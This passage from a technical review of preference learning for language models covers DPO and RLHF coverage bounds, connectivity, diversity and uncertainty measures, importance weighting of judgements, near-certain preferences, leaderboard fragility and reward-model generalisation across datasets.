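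Song and colleagues' own counterexample is stricter because it requires the scores implied by the trained model to be close to the true scores, not just to differ from one another by the right amount. Even so, some probability can leak to a response that the starting model never gives. If each implied score is 0.01 too low and β is 0.1, the leak is about 10%, and the KL divergence is infinite. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that it is unclear whether DPO would ever produce such a model. The objection is fair, since the counterexample shows only that accuracy on the data does not rule the model out.

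Reinforcement learning prevents the leak by computing the KL penalty on responses that the model writes during training. If the model starts to give the third reply, the penalty rises, and it rises without limit if the starting model never gives that reply. Song and colleagues assume that the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, which developers can ensure by clipping them. No score can then make up for an unlimited penalty, and the trained model's KL divergence is at most 2R/β. Partial coverage within that distance is enough to guarantee

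shortfall ≤ constant · C · √ε

The shortfall is how far the trained model falls below the best achievable balance of true reward and KL penalty. ε is the reward model's mean squared error on the data. DPO has a bound of the same form, but with the global coverage constant as C.

The constant for partial coverage can also be very large. If R is 1 and β is 0.1, the limit on KL divergence is 20 nats, and the exact solution from the first section allows a ratio of up to e²⁰, or about 485 million. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer one method to the other, but it doesn't provide a figure a developer could use.

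Song and colleagues also tested a remedy that needs no new human judgements. They added a KL penalty, computed on the model's own responses, to DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, the penalty cut a 2.8-billion-parameter model's KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 51%. The experiment supports their account of responses but does not test unfamiliar prompts, because the test posts came from the same dataset as the training posts.

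### When the prompts change as well

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, allow the prompts in use to differ from the prompts in the data. They bound the gap between a model's measured performance and its true performance by a sum of three terms. One is sampling error, from testing on a limited number of prompts and responses. Another comes from clipping extreme values in the KL penalty, which developers do to keep training stable. The third, the reward-shift term, isolates the effect of poor coverage:

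reward-shift error ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √L

L is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of data it learned from. The χ² divergence measures how far the prompts and responses in use, taken together, have moved from that data. The factor √(1 + χ²) is the root mean square of the coverage ratio over the data, and it is closely related to effective sample size, which the next section explains.

Using an average instead of a maximum gives a smaller factor. For the response that went from 1/1,000 to 1/2, it is 15.8 instead of 500. Multiplying 15.8 by √L, which is about 0.025 in that example, gives 0.4, which equals the error found above.

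Tang and colleagues also show that the factor is at most the product of a prompt factor and a response factor. If questions about guarantees make up 1% of the shop's comparisons but 20% of what customers ask, the prompt factor is about 2.2. If the comparisons include no such questions, the factor is infinite and the bound gives no assurance, however accurate the reward model is about parcels.

More comparisons of the same kind can reduce L, but only comparisons closer to real use can reduce the other factor in the formula. Tang and colleagues give no rule for dividing a budget between these two kinds of comparison. A developer would also struggle to calculate the bound, because L is the error relative to people's true reward, which comparisons do not directly reveal.

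### Good coverage with lopsided counts

Even excellent coverage does not guarantee a good result, because the relative numbers of comparisons can change what a model learns. Gopalan and colleagues prove this with an example of three responses, A, B and C, which should score 2, 3 and 1 points. The starting model gives each response a third of the time, so no coverage ratio can exceed 3. But the model has only one adjustable number, θ, and gives A, B and C in the proportions e^θ : e^−θ : 1, so any change that makes A more common makes B less common.

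If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, people mostly choose A, and DPO raises θ to fit those choices, which lowers the probability of B, the best response. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, DPO lowers θ and the model improves. The results below are for β = 1.

| Comparisons | A (2 points) | B (3 points) | C (1 point) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
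| Nearly all between A and C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| Nearly all between A and B | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |

The example assumes unlimited data and labels that reflect people's real preferences. But the model is too rigid to fit every preference, so it fits the preference pairs that come up most often. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would have raised the average reward, even with the same language model.

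Real language models have billions of parameters, but there are far more possible prompts and responses, so Gopalan and colleagues expect the same kind of misfit. They added extra terms to the DPO loss to absorb it and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, a general set of AI-labeled comparisons. The model scored 39% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, against 27% with ordinary DPO and 25% before training. The improvement fits their diagnosis, but they did not vary the relative counts, so we can't tell from this experiment how often lopsided counts reverse a preference in practice.

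### Connectivity

A separate reward model has a similar weakness. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that its loss also weights each pair of responses by how often the pair appears in the data. They propose a measure called connectivity, which depends on the comparisons, on the responses in use, and on what the reward model is able to represent:

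connectivity = min over f, g of [average of (Δf − Δg)² over the comparisons] / [variance of f − g over responses in use]

Here f and g are any two reward models that training could produce, and Δf is the difference between the scores that f gives to the two responses in a pair. The numerator measures how much f and g disagree about the comparisons, and the denominator measures how much they disagree about responses to the same prompt in use. Connectivity is the lowest value of the fraction over all choices of f and g. If two reward models agree on every comparison but disagree in use, connectivity is zero, and no amount of the same kind of data can show which one is right.

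The shop's politeness-only and honesty-only reward models are such a pair. Suppose half the replies in use are pleasant falsehoods and half are blunt truths. Connectivity is then zero with the original data and rises to 0.36 when the shop adds the 20 comparisons that set honesty against politeness. If the shop keeps those 20 but copies the other 200 ten times, connectivity falls to 0.04.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the reward model's squared error in use is at most proportional to a term that shrinks with more independent comparisons, divided by connectivity. The size of the true score differences also matters, because a small error can reverse a narrow preference but not a wide one. In simulations with 16 possible responses, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but accuracy was sometimes poor even when connectivity was high.

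They also tried the measure on real data. They took 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and used each set to train a reward head, a single layer that turns a frozen language model's internal features into a score. They then tested all four heads on UltraFeedback, with new labels from another reward model.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average margin | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
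| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |

The number of pairs was the same each time, so it can't explain the eight-point spread in accuracy. The first two datasets, which concentrate on safety, have the lowest connectivity and the lowest accuracy. Within each half of the table, though, the dataset with higher connectivity had slightly lower accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues explain UltraFeedback's lead over SHP by its larger margins, the gaps between the reward model's learned scores. That may be right, but with only four datasets, an explanation that can draw on two quantities is easy to fit.

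A developer could in principle calculate connectivity before paying for labels, because the formula uses the responses that people compare but not their choices. The calculation still requires a sample of the responses the model gives in use.

### Measures based on embeddings

Many practical measures start from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. A diversity score measures how spread out a dataset's embeddings are. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) distinguishes scores based on distances between individual examples from scores that summarise the structure of the whole set, such as the Vendi score. A coverage score compares the dataset with a larger pool. One example is facility location, which measures how close each item in the pool is to its nearest neighbour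 in the dataset.

Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, tested eleven existing measures of data diversity. They built 53 datasets of 10,000 example answers each, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each one, and checked whether the measures predicted scores on two chat benchmarks. They then repeated the test with Qwen-2.5-7B and 25 datasets. Vocabulary counts did not predict the scores of either model. Most of the embedding measures predicted Llama's scores well, but several were much worse at predicting Qwen's.

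| Measure | Correlation with performance, Llama | Correlation with performance, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct words | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Vendi score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Evenness across clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

NovelSum, a measure developed by Yang and colleagues, gives most weight to the distance between an example and its nearest neighbours. It also increases distances in crowded areas such as mathematics and code, where similar-looking examples can still contain different information.

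These correlations probably overstate how much breadth matters. Some datasets were 100 distinct examples repeated many times, and others came from sources that may have differed in quality as well as diversity. The benchmarks tested general chat, so the study does not show that any measure predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Embedding scores would also miss the shop's problem, because they measure how varied the chats are, not whether politeness and honesty ever conflict in them.

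Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, look for more meaningful units inside the language model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. Some features are easy to recognise, such as requests for help with burglary or exam cheating. They take a sample from the target domain, have a language model pick out the relevant features, and calculate what fraction of the relevant features in the sample also appear in the training data.

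This fraction had a correlation of 0.95 with performance at detecting toxic requests. One experiment separated breadth from number by spreading a fixed total of 200 synthetic examples over 30%, 60%, 90% and then all of the missing features. Performance rose at every step, whereas extra examples for the same features helped only a little. Filling in missing features also raised a reward model's accuracy from 62.9% to 76.2%, compared with 71.2% for the full human-annotated dataset.

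This is good evidence that breadth helps when a developer has a sample of the target domain, but we can infer little from it about situations that nobody sampled. The measure is also easy to satisfy, because a feature counts as present if a single example activates it. The shop's chats would activate features for both politeness and honesty, so they would appear to cover both completely.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

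Xiong and colleagues describe a measure that would catch the shop's problem. Let d be the difference between the features of two responses, and let S be the identity matrix plus the sum of d dᵀ over all the comparisons in the data. The uncertainty about a new comparison is then

√(dᵀ S⁻¹ d)

The value is small if the data contain many comparisons with a similar difference, and large if they contain none. In the shop's data, every chosen reply was one unit more polite and one unit more honest, so d is always (1, 1). The uncertainty is 0.07 for another comparison like these, and 1.41 for the guarantee, where one reply is more honest and the other more polite. Copying the data ten times leaves the 1.41 unchanged, while adding the 20 comparisons in which honesty and politeness conflict reduces it to 0.22.

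The calculation works this well because the example has only two features, and they are the right ones. Xiong and colleagues' guarantees assume that people's true reward is a weighted sum of known features. If a real network's features don't distinguish politeness from honesty, the measure can't show that the data fail to separate them.

A different approach is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. *RewardUQ* (2026) calls such ensembles the predominant way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. In the simplest version, the models differ only in their random starting points, which is enough to make their scores differ. The ten models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) learned from the same data but gave different scores to the same responses. The method needs no description of the intended environment, because a developer can check for disagreement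 on each new response as it arrives.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) provides the best evidence that disagreement predicts quality on unfamiliar data. It used a simulated set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with two reward models and a gold reward. On ordinary responses, disagreement between the two models had almost no correlation with the gold reward (−0.05). On unusual responses, which another model had generated to provoke disagreement, the correlation was −0.70. Strong disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but weak disagreement is little help in judging which of two responses is better.

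An alarm may also have a cause other than poor coverage. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty due to inconsistent labels from uncertainty due to unfamiliar inputs, and only the second is a sign of poor coverage. Disagreement could become less informative when a model takes many actions in a row, though the evidence for this comes from a different kind of model. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) examined ensembles that predict how a physical scene will develop. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the actual error for predictions one step ahead on familiar scenes, but it ranked errors less well as the predictions reached further ahead.

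Disagreement between reward models cannot reveal an error they all share. If the shop trained ten reward models from one pretrained model that was biased towards politeness, all ten might score the pleasant falsehood about the guarantee above the truth, and their agreement would look like confidence.

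## What happens when a few judgements carry most of the weight

A small part of a large dataset can have most of the influence on training, whether developers weight some judgements heavily on purpose or as a side effect of copying and mixing data.

### Effective sample size

Statisticians summarise uneven weights with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here w is the weight of a judgement, and both sums run over all the judgements. The result is the number of equally weighted judgements whose average would have the same random error. If all the weights are equal, the result is the actual number of judgements.

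Suppose a dataset has 1,000 judgements, of which ten have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1. The weights add up to 1,990, so the ten carry about half of the total. The squared weights add up to 100,990, and 1,990² / 100,990 is about 39. An average over this dataset is therefore about as noisy as one over 39 equally weighted judgements, and raising the ten weights further would move this number towards 10.

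The weights that developers give to strong preferences are usually much milder. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) multiplies the loss on each comparison by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how strongly the labeller preferred the chosen response. If each weight applied to a third of 1,000 comparisons, the effective sample size would still be 857. The paper argues for these weights on the grounds that slight preferences, which count for less, contain more labelling errors. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used the same loss for 70-billion-parameter reward models, citing evidence that it works better than the unweighted loss. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) objects that 3, 2 and 1 are arbitrary, because no model of how people give such ratings leads to them.

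Correcting poor coverage by weighting also reduces the effective sample size. In the last section, questions about guarantees made up 1% of the shop's comparisons but 20% of what customers asked. To match customers' questions, the shop could give each of those comparisons a weight of 20 and each of the others 0.81. With 10,000 comparisons, the effective sample size would be about 2,150. This is 10,000 divided by 1 + χ², where 1 + χ² is the square of the prompt factor in Tang and colleagues' bound.

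The effective sample size can be large even when the important judgements carry little weight. If the shop gives each of its 200 uninformative comparisons a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 200, but the 20 comparisons that set honesty against politeness carry only 0.1% of the weight.

### How the effect of a weight shrinks

Training a network is not like taking an average, because each judgement's influence changes as the network learns. Let m be the margin, the amount by which the chosen response outscores the rejected one. The weighted loss on a comparison is w · log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its pull on the margin, meaning the size of its gradient, is

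w / (1 + eᵐ)

The pull shrinks as the margin m grows, as with DPO's automatic weighting. When m is large, the pull is about w · e⁻ᵐ, so an extra margin of log 100, or about 4.6, offsets a weight of 100. For example, a comparison with weight 1 and margin 3 has a pull of 0.047, and a comparison with weight 100 and margin 7.6 has a pull of 0.050.

Suppose two comparisons have nothing in common, so that training can raise each margin separately. If both margins start at zero and training proceeds in small steps, then

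eᵐ + m − 1 = w · t

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Training time (*t*) | Margin with weight 1 | Margin with weight 100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.44 | 89 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 13.8 | 1.5 |

At first the heavier comparison's margin is nearly 100 times as large as the lighter one's. Later the difference settles at 4.6 while both margins keep growing, so the ratio falls slowly towards 1. Only the ratio matters for a model that just has to pick the better response, because multiplying every score by the same number changes none of its choices.

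This assumes that the model can fit every judgement. If two labellers disagree about the same pair, and one judgement has a weight of 100 and the other a weight of 1, the best the model can do, however long it trains, is predict the heavier judgement with a probability of 99%. But preference datasets often contain only one judgement per pair, or at most a few, as *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) points out. A model with billions of parameters may be able to fit them all.

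### Classifiers trained for a very long time

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights lose their effect in real networks. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, the weights no longer clearly correlated with the share of images classified as dogs, even for images of neither animal.

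The final models also largely agreed on individual images, with 82% of the differently weighted models giving the same label to an average test image. Networks that differed only in their random starting points agreed less, at 78%. The comparison is a little unfair because each weighted model's label was a majority vote of nine networks, but a 256-fold weight clearly had little lasting effect.

In these experiments, however, removing examples had a lasting effect. A network trained on fewer cat images classified more images as dogs, and giving the remaining cat images extra weight did not correct this in the long run.

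The result also held for text. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise whether two sentences had the same meaning. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, but with the more extreme weights, the model's behaviour took more than 100 passes to settle.

Regularisation can restore some of the weights' effect. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, stops the margins from growing without limit, and networks trained with one still responded to the weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not help. A network with batch normalisation, which rescales the activity inside each layer, also kept some of the effect after 1,000 passes, though Byrd and Lipton could not explain why. They point out that a weight's real strength therefore depends on the L2 penalty, which developers set for other reasons.

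Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved part of this for linear classifiers. If the classifier can separate its training data, it approaches the boundary with the widest margin, whatever the weights. After t steps, its distance from that boundary is at most proportional to

(log n + KL(p ‖ w) + M) / (γ · log t)

Here n is the number of examples, γ is the widest possible margin, and M limits how extreme the weights can be. The KL divergence compares the weights with p, which lists how much each example helps determine the final boundary. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect how fast the classifier learns but not the boundary it ends up with. Weighting the hardest examples speeds up learning, since they determine the boundary, and weighting easy ones slows it down. Progress is slow either way because the bound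 shrinks with the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving its value at 1,000 steps takes a million steps. When the classifier can't separate the data, however, the weights permanently affect the solution.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain more simply why the weights don't affect the final boundary. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and copies of an example don't move the widest-margin boundary.

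### Making the weights last

Wang and colleagues blame the logistic loss for this, not the size of the network. They propose a loss that falls more slowly, in proportion to a power of 1/m. If the loss is 1/m, the pull is w/m², so an example with a weight of 100 needs ten times the margin of an ordinary one before their pulls are equal. With the logistic loss, it needs a margin only 4.6 larger. The tenfold ratio stays the same as the margins grow. In image tests, the new loss gave up to 9% better accuracy than the usual loss with the same weights. But the weights needed can be very large. In their theoretical setting, making up for a tenfold shortage of examples takes a weight of about 1,000.

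*Importance Tempering* (Lu, Izzo and colleagues, 2022) applies the adjustment inside the loss, multiplying the margin instead of the loss itself. Rare groups get a smaller multiplier, so the network has to give them a wider margin. The paper tests this on ten kinds of image, five of which had a hundredth as many examples as the others. Accuracy on the least accurately classified kind rose from 21.5% with no correction to 57.2%.

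Both methods make the effect of the weights last longer, which helps only if the weights were sensible. A developer who had given the shop's 200 uninformative comparisons a weight of 100 would do better to let the effect fade.

### Short fine-tuning runs

Reward models are usually trained for one pass over the data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tried one, two and three passes. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) used two when training a small set of added parameters, and one when training the whole network, which was more prone to overfitting.

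If reward models behave like Byrd and Lipton's classifiers, the weights given to judgements still have much of their effect when training stops. This is an inference, since those experiments used images and sentence pairs instead of human preferences.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) provide the closest theory in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They study a simplified two-layer network that learns one distinction at a time, starting with those that have the most examples. If the common classes have R times as many examples as the rare ones, the network learns to tell the common classes apart roughly √R times sooner than the rare ones. Suitable weights make it learn every distinction at about the same speed, but training eventually produces the same network with or without them.

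They also trained a small network to recognise four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with ten. Without weighting, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but needed 183 steps to tell the two rare ones apart. With weighting, it had improved on all four by step 70. If both runs had stopped at step 70, the weighting would have made a large difference.

In the customer-service example, the delay can be calculated exactly. Giving the 200 uninformative comparisons a weight of 100 cuts the other 20's share of the total by a factor of 91. If the total weight and the learning rate stay the same, the reward model needs 91 times as many steps to learn the same preference for honesty. A developer who stopped after the usual single pass would see almost none of it. (Copying every comparison equally, as in Gao and colleagues' four-pass test, is a different case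 because it leaves each one's share unchanged.)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes it even harder to train long enough for the effect of the weights to fade. The DPO margin is β times the change in the log odds between the two responses. If β is 0.1, an extra margin of 4.6 requires a further change of 46 in the log odds, which multiplies the odds by about 10²⁰. Long before that, the model would have moved very far from its starting point and probably become worse through over-optimisation, so waiting for the effect to fade isn't practical.

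Pretraining provides evidence that loss weights can still matter in language models at the end of a realistic run. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) describes a test that used 30 billion tokens (pieces of text), with seven times as much general knowledge as mathematics, and varied only the rule for weighting the loss. A rule that adjusted the weights during training gave a final score on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, 12 points higher than equal weights did. Pretraining differs from preference learning, but both usually stop long before the model has fitted all its data.

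The effect of weighting examples may also depend on the model's size and which parameters are trained. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier work in which weighting affected larger models less than smaller ones. It studies retraining only the last layer, where the model may have too few adjustable parameters to fit every example, so weighting can have a lasting effect. The same could be true of a reward head on a frozen language model, like those in Pukdee and colleagues' experiment.

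### Near-certain preferences

An extra margin of 4.6 turns an even preference into one of 99%, so heavy weights can push a reward model towards near-certainty. Long training can do the same. If each pair has only one judgement, the data are unanimous about every pair, even though a second labeller might disagree. The Bradley–Terry model represents unanimity as an infinite difference in score. *Reward Model Distillation* notes that under DPO, the ideal trained model then never gives the rejected response, however large β is.

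Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that near-certain preferences can make predictions about other pairs unstable. In the Bradley–Terry model, score differences add up, so odds multiply:

odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C)

Suppose a customer is wrong about her guarantee, and the possible replies are a blunt correction, an insult and a pleasant falsehood. People prefer the correction to the insult 99% of the time, and the insult to the falsehood only 1% of the time. The odds are 99 and 1/99, which multiply to 1, so the model predicts that people will prefer the correction to the falsehood 50% of the time. If the first preference were 99.9% instead, the prediction would rise to 91%.

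| A over B | B over C | Predicted preference for A over C |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1% | 33% |
| 99% | 1% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 91% |

The jump occurs because scores have to change a lot to move a probability that is already close to 100%. Going from 99% to 99.9% requires a 2.3-point increase in the score difference, and the same change has a far larger effect on the probability in a close contest. The jump also requires two strong preferences that nearly cancel. If people preferred A to B 99% of the time and B to C 99% of the time, the model would give A a nearly 100% chance of beating C, and small changes in those preferences would hardly affect that probability.

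A single heavily weighted judgement can cause such a jump. Suppose A beats B in 999 of 1,000 comparisons. Giving the one dissenting judgement a weight of 10 lowers the fitted probability that A beats B from 99.9% to 99%, and the predicted probability that A beats C drops from 91% to 50%. Nobody has directly compared the correction with the falsehood, so the model's answer on honesty depends on how often people misjudged an insult. Direct comparisons between the two would give a much more reliable answer.

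Xu and Kankanhalli also tested language models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the comparisons, and the second beat the third in anything from 0% to 100% of them, in steps of five percentage points. The data never compared the first animal with the third. As the researchers varied the second preference, the model went from almost never choosing the first animal over the third to almost always choosing it. The formula predicts a sharp change, from 0% to 84% as the second preference rises from 0% to 5%. When the first preference was 50% instead of 99%, the model's choices changed more gradually.

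This supports the general idea but not the exact formula. Some large swings occurred where the formula predicts none. Xu and Kankanhalli suspect these may be due to the model's existing biases and difficulties in training. Steps of five points are also too coarse to show the effect of a change as small as 99% to 99.9%.

Strong preferences are more common with some reward models than with others. A 70-billion-parameter reward model assigned a probability of at least 99% to the labellers' choice for 1,795 of 8,552 pairs (21%) from a public dataset of human comparisons. A smaller, older model did so for only 167.

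Xu and Kankanhalli see a trade-off between representing strong preferences faithfully and keeping other predictions stable. They suggest that instability may be more acceptable in a model that only has to suppress unsafe behaviour in a limited domain than in a general assistant. They also prove that models of longer rankings are less sensitive than models of pairs, although such rankings cost more to collect. Another option is to limit how strong the learned preferences become. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes a method called IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. The squared loss discourages large changes from the starting odds between two responses, even if the labellers were unanimous.

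### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for influential judgements in data where nobody had given any judgement extra weight. They studied leaderboards that use the Bradley–Terry model to rank chatbots, such as Chatbot Arena, a public website where users write a prompt and vote for the better of two models' answers. They used a fast approximation to find votes whose removal might change the ranking, then removed those votes and recalculated the scores exactly.

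Removing two of 57,477 votes, or 0.003%, was enough to change the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the second-place version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have a large influence because more surprising results affect the ranking more. If a model is expected to win 95% of the time, a loss has 19 times the influence of a win.

| Dataset | Judges | Votes removed to change the top model | Share of votes |
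|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The ranking on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, was much more stable. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and its questions may explain this. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking was also fairly stable when a language model judged. MT-bench also compares only six models, and a ranking is harder to overturn when the leaders' scores are further apart.

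The two votes were a worst case. When the researchers removed 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes at random, about 575 at a time, the top model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. Chatbot Arena also publishes rankings in which models share a place if their confidence intervals overlap. These rankings were more robust, but removing 29 votes still changed which models shared first place.

These results do not show that two comparisons could change a model's values. A ranking changes abruptly when two nearly equal scores cross, even if neither score has moved much. A learned value is a tendency across many situations, and a small change in a reward model's scores usually has a small effect on it. If β is 0.1, a 0.01-point change in the gap between two responses' scores changes their relative odds by about 10%. Best-of-n sampling is more like a ranking because it keeps only the highest-scoring response,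 but a near-tie on one prompt affects only that prompt.

Reward models also differ from leaderboards in that their parameters affect the scores of every response, whereas a leaderboard has one score per chatbot. An unusual comparison might therefore have little effect, or it might influence replies to prompts that seem unrelated. To find out, researchers would have to remove the most influential comparisons, retrain both the reward model and the language model, and test the result on distinguishing cases. Huang and colleagues recalculated rankings but did not retrain any models.

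## Reward models tested on unfamiliar preferences

A reward model that accurately predicts held-out comparisons from its own dataset may have learned what people want, or only patterns specific to that dataset. Testing it on comparisons that someone else collected for the same purpose is one way to find out. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* did this with three datasets about helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL).

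Datasets with the same aim can differ in the length of their text, who labelled them, and what the labels measure. Prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, while preferred responses average 389 and 56 tokens, respectively. People labelled both of those datasets, whereas GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. PKU-SafeRLHF records which of two responses is safer, while RAIL contains scores for responses on several criteria for responsible AI.

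### Students and weaker teachers

The study's results are complicated by its second purpose, which was to simulate a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. For each dataset, a small model (the teacher) learned from half of the training comparisons with their original labels. The teacher then labelled the other half, and a larger model (the student) learned from those labels. The Llama teacher had 1 billion parameters and the Qwen teacher had 1.7 billion; their students each had 8 billion. The researchers also trained models of the students' size on original labels to see how well they could do without a weak teacher.

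The students usually did well on familiar data. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 picked the preferred response in 75.7% of HelpSteer3's test comparisons, 1.7 percentage points more than its teacher. The same student scored 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. A student trained on Anthropic Helpful scored 72.6% on that test.

Most students still beat their teachers on unfamiliar datasets, so the gains from using a larger model were partly real, but they sometimes disappeared. A Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless beat its teacher by 3.1 points on that dataset but only matched it on RAIL. A Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with a method that encourages confident predictions beat its teacher by 1.2 points on that dataset but did slightly worse than its teacher on Anthropic Harmless.

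### Weak labels and narrow data

On Anthropic Helpful, a Llama model scored 72.6% when trained on that dataset's original labels and 61.0% when trained on HelpSteer3's. Training on a different dataset therefore lowered the score by about 12 points, and replacing HelpSteer3's labels with the teacher's lowered it by about 7 more, to 54.4%.

This was one of the worst cases. The losses were smaller on average across all 24 combinations of model family, training dataset and unfamiliar test dataset, and weak labels accounted for a smaller share of the total loss.

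| Cause of lost accuracy | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a different dataset | none | 5.22 points |
| Labels from a weaker teacher | 1.01 points | 1.15 points |

Weak labels reduced performance by about one point on both familiar and unfamiliar test data. The change of dataset reduced it by more than four times as much, and better labels would not have recovered that loss.

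More training comparisons would probably not have recovered much of it either. Anthropic Helpful has more than six times as many as HelpSteer3, but models trained on its original labels correctly predicted UltraFeedback's preferences 73.4% of the time on average, compared with 72.7% for models trained on HelpSteer3.

The loss also depended heavily on the subject. The accuracies in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* give an average loss of 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. Training on a different dataset sometimes improved accuracy. On PKU-SafeRLHF's test, Llama scored 89.3% when trained on that dataset's original labels and 96.5% when trained on RAIL, which is less than a third as large. Qwen showed the same pattern. The study doesn't explain this, but the results show that training on a dataset doesn't always produce the most accurate reward model for that dataset.

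It would also be wrong to count the whole 5.22 points as brittleness. If HelpSteer3's annotators and GPT-4 disagree about what makes an answer good, no reward model can satisfy both, however well it generalises. The researchers acknowledge that prompts, response styles and labelling policies all changed together, so they can't say how much each contributed. (Connectivity, which takes no account of the labels, might help to separate the first two from the third.)

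Weak labels may also lower a model's performance by more than a point when the labeller is judging unfamiliar data. Each teacher above labelled the kind of data it had learned from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) gave teachers unfamiliar data. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, a stronger model trained on these labels did worse than the teacher. A shop could have the same problem if it hired people who knew only about parcels to judge replies about guarantees.

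The remedy was to train several teachers and let the student learn how much weight to give each. By the end of training, the student usually gave the best teacher the most weight. Unequal weighting can therefore improve robustness if the more reliable judges count for more.

### Keeping internal features close to the original

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* also proposes a partial repair. A pretrained model may already have internal features that are useful for judging many kinds of response, and training on one dataset may replace them with features that work only there. To discourage this, the researchers added a term to the student's loss:

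loss = preference loss + λ · D

D is the mean squared difference between the student's internal activity in the last layer and that of a frozen copy of the original model, measured over the words of both responses. The researchers called the method anchoring.

Anchoring reduced the average loss on unfamiliar datasets from 6.37 points to 5.45 by cutting the part due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. The other 5.22 points are the loss for models trained on the original labels without anchoring, and the study doesn't report how anchoring would affect those models. The evidence for anchoring is therefore stronger as a remedy for weak labels than for narrow data.

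Individual results also varied widely around the average. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 improved on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%, while the Qwen student fell from 59.4% to 56.8%.

The researchers checked whether changing the model less would work as well. They trained Llama on HelpSteer3 in several ways and measured each student's advantage over its teacher on Anthropic Helpful.

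| Method | Advantage over the teacher |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.5 points |
| Fewer adjustable parameters | 2.9 points |
| Stopping early | 3.8 points |
| Scaling the finished update down to 75% | 4.1 points |
| Penalising changes to the parameters | 4.2 points |
| Anchoring | 8.2 points |

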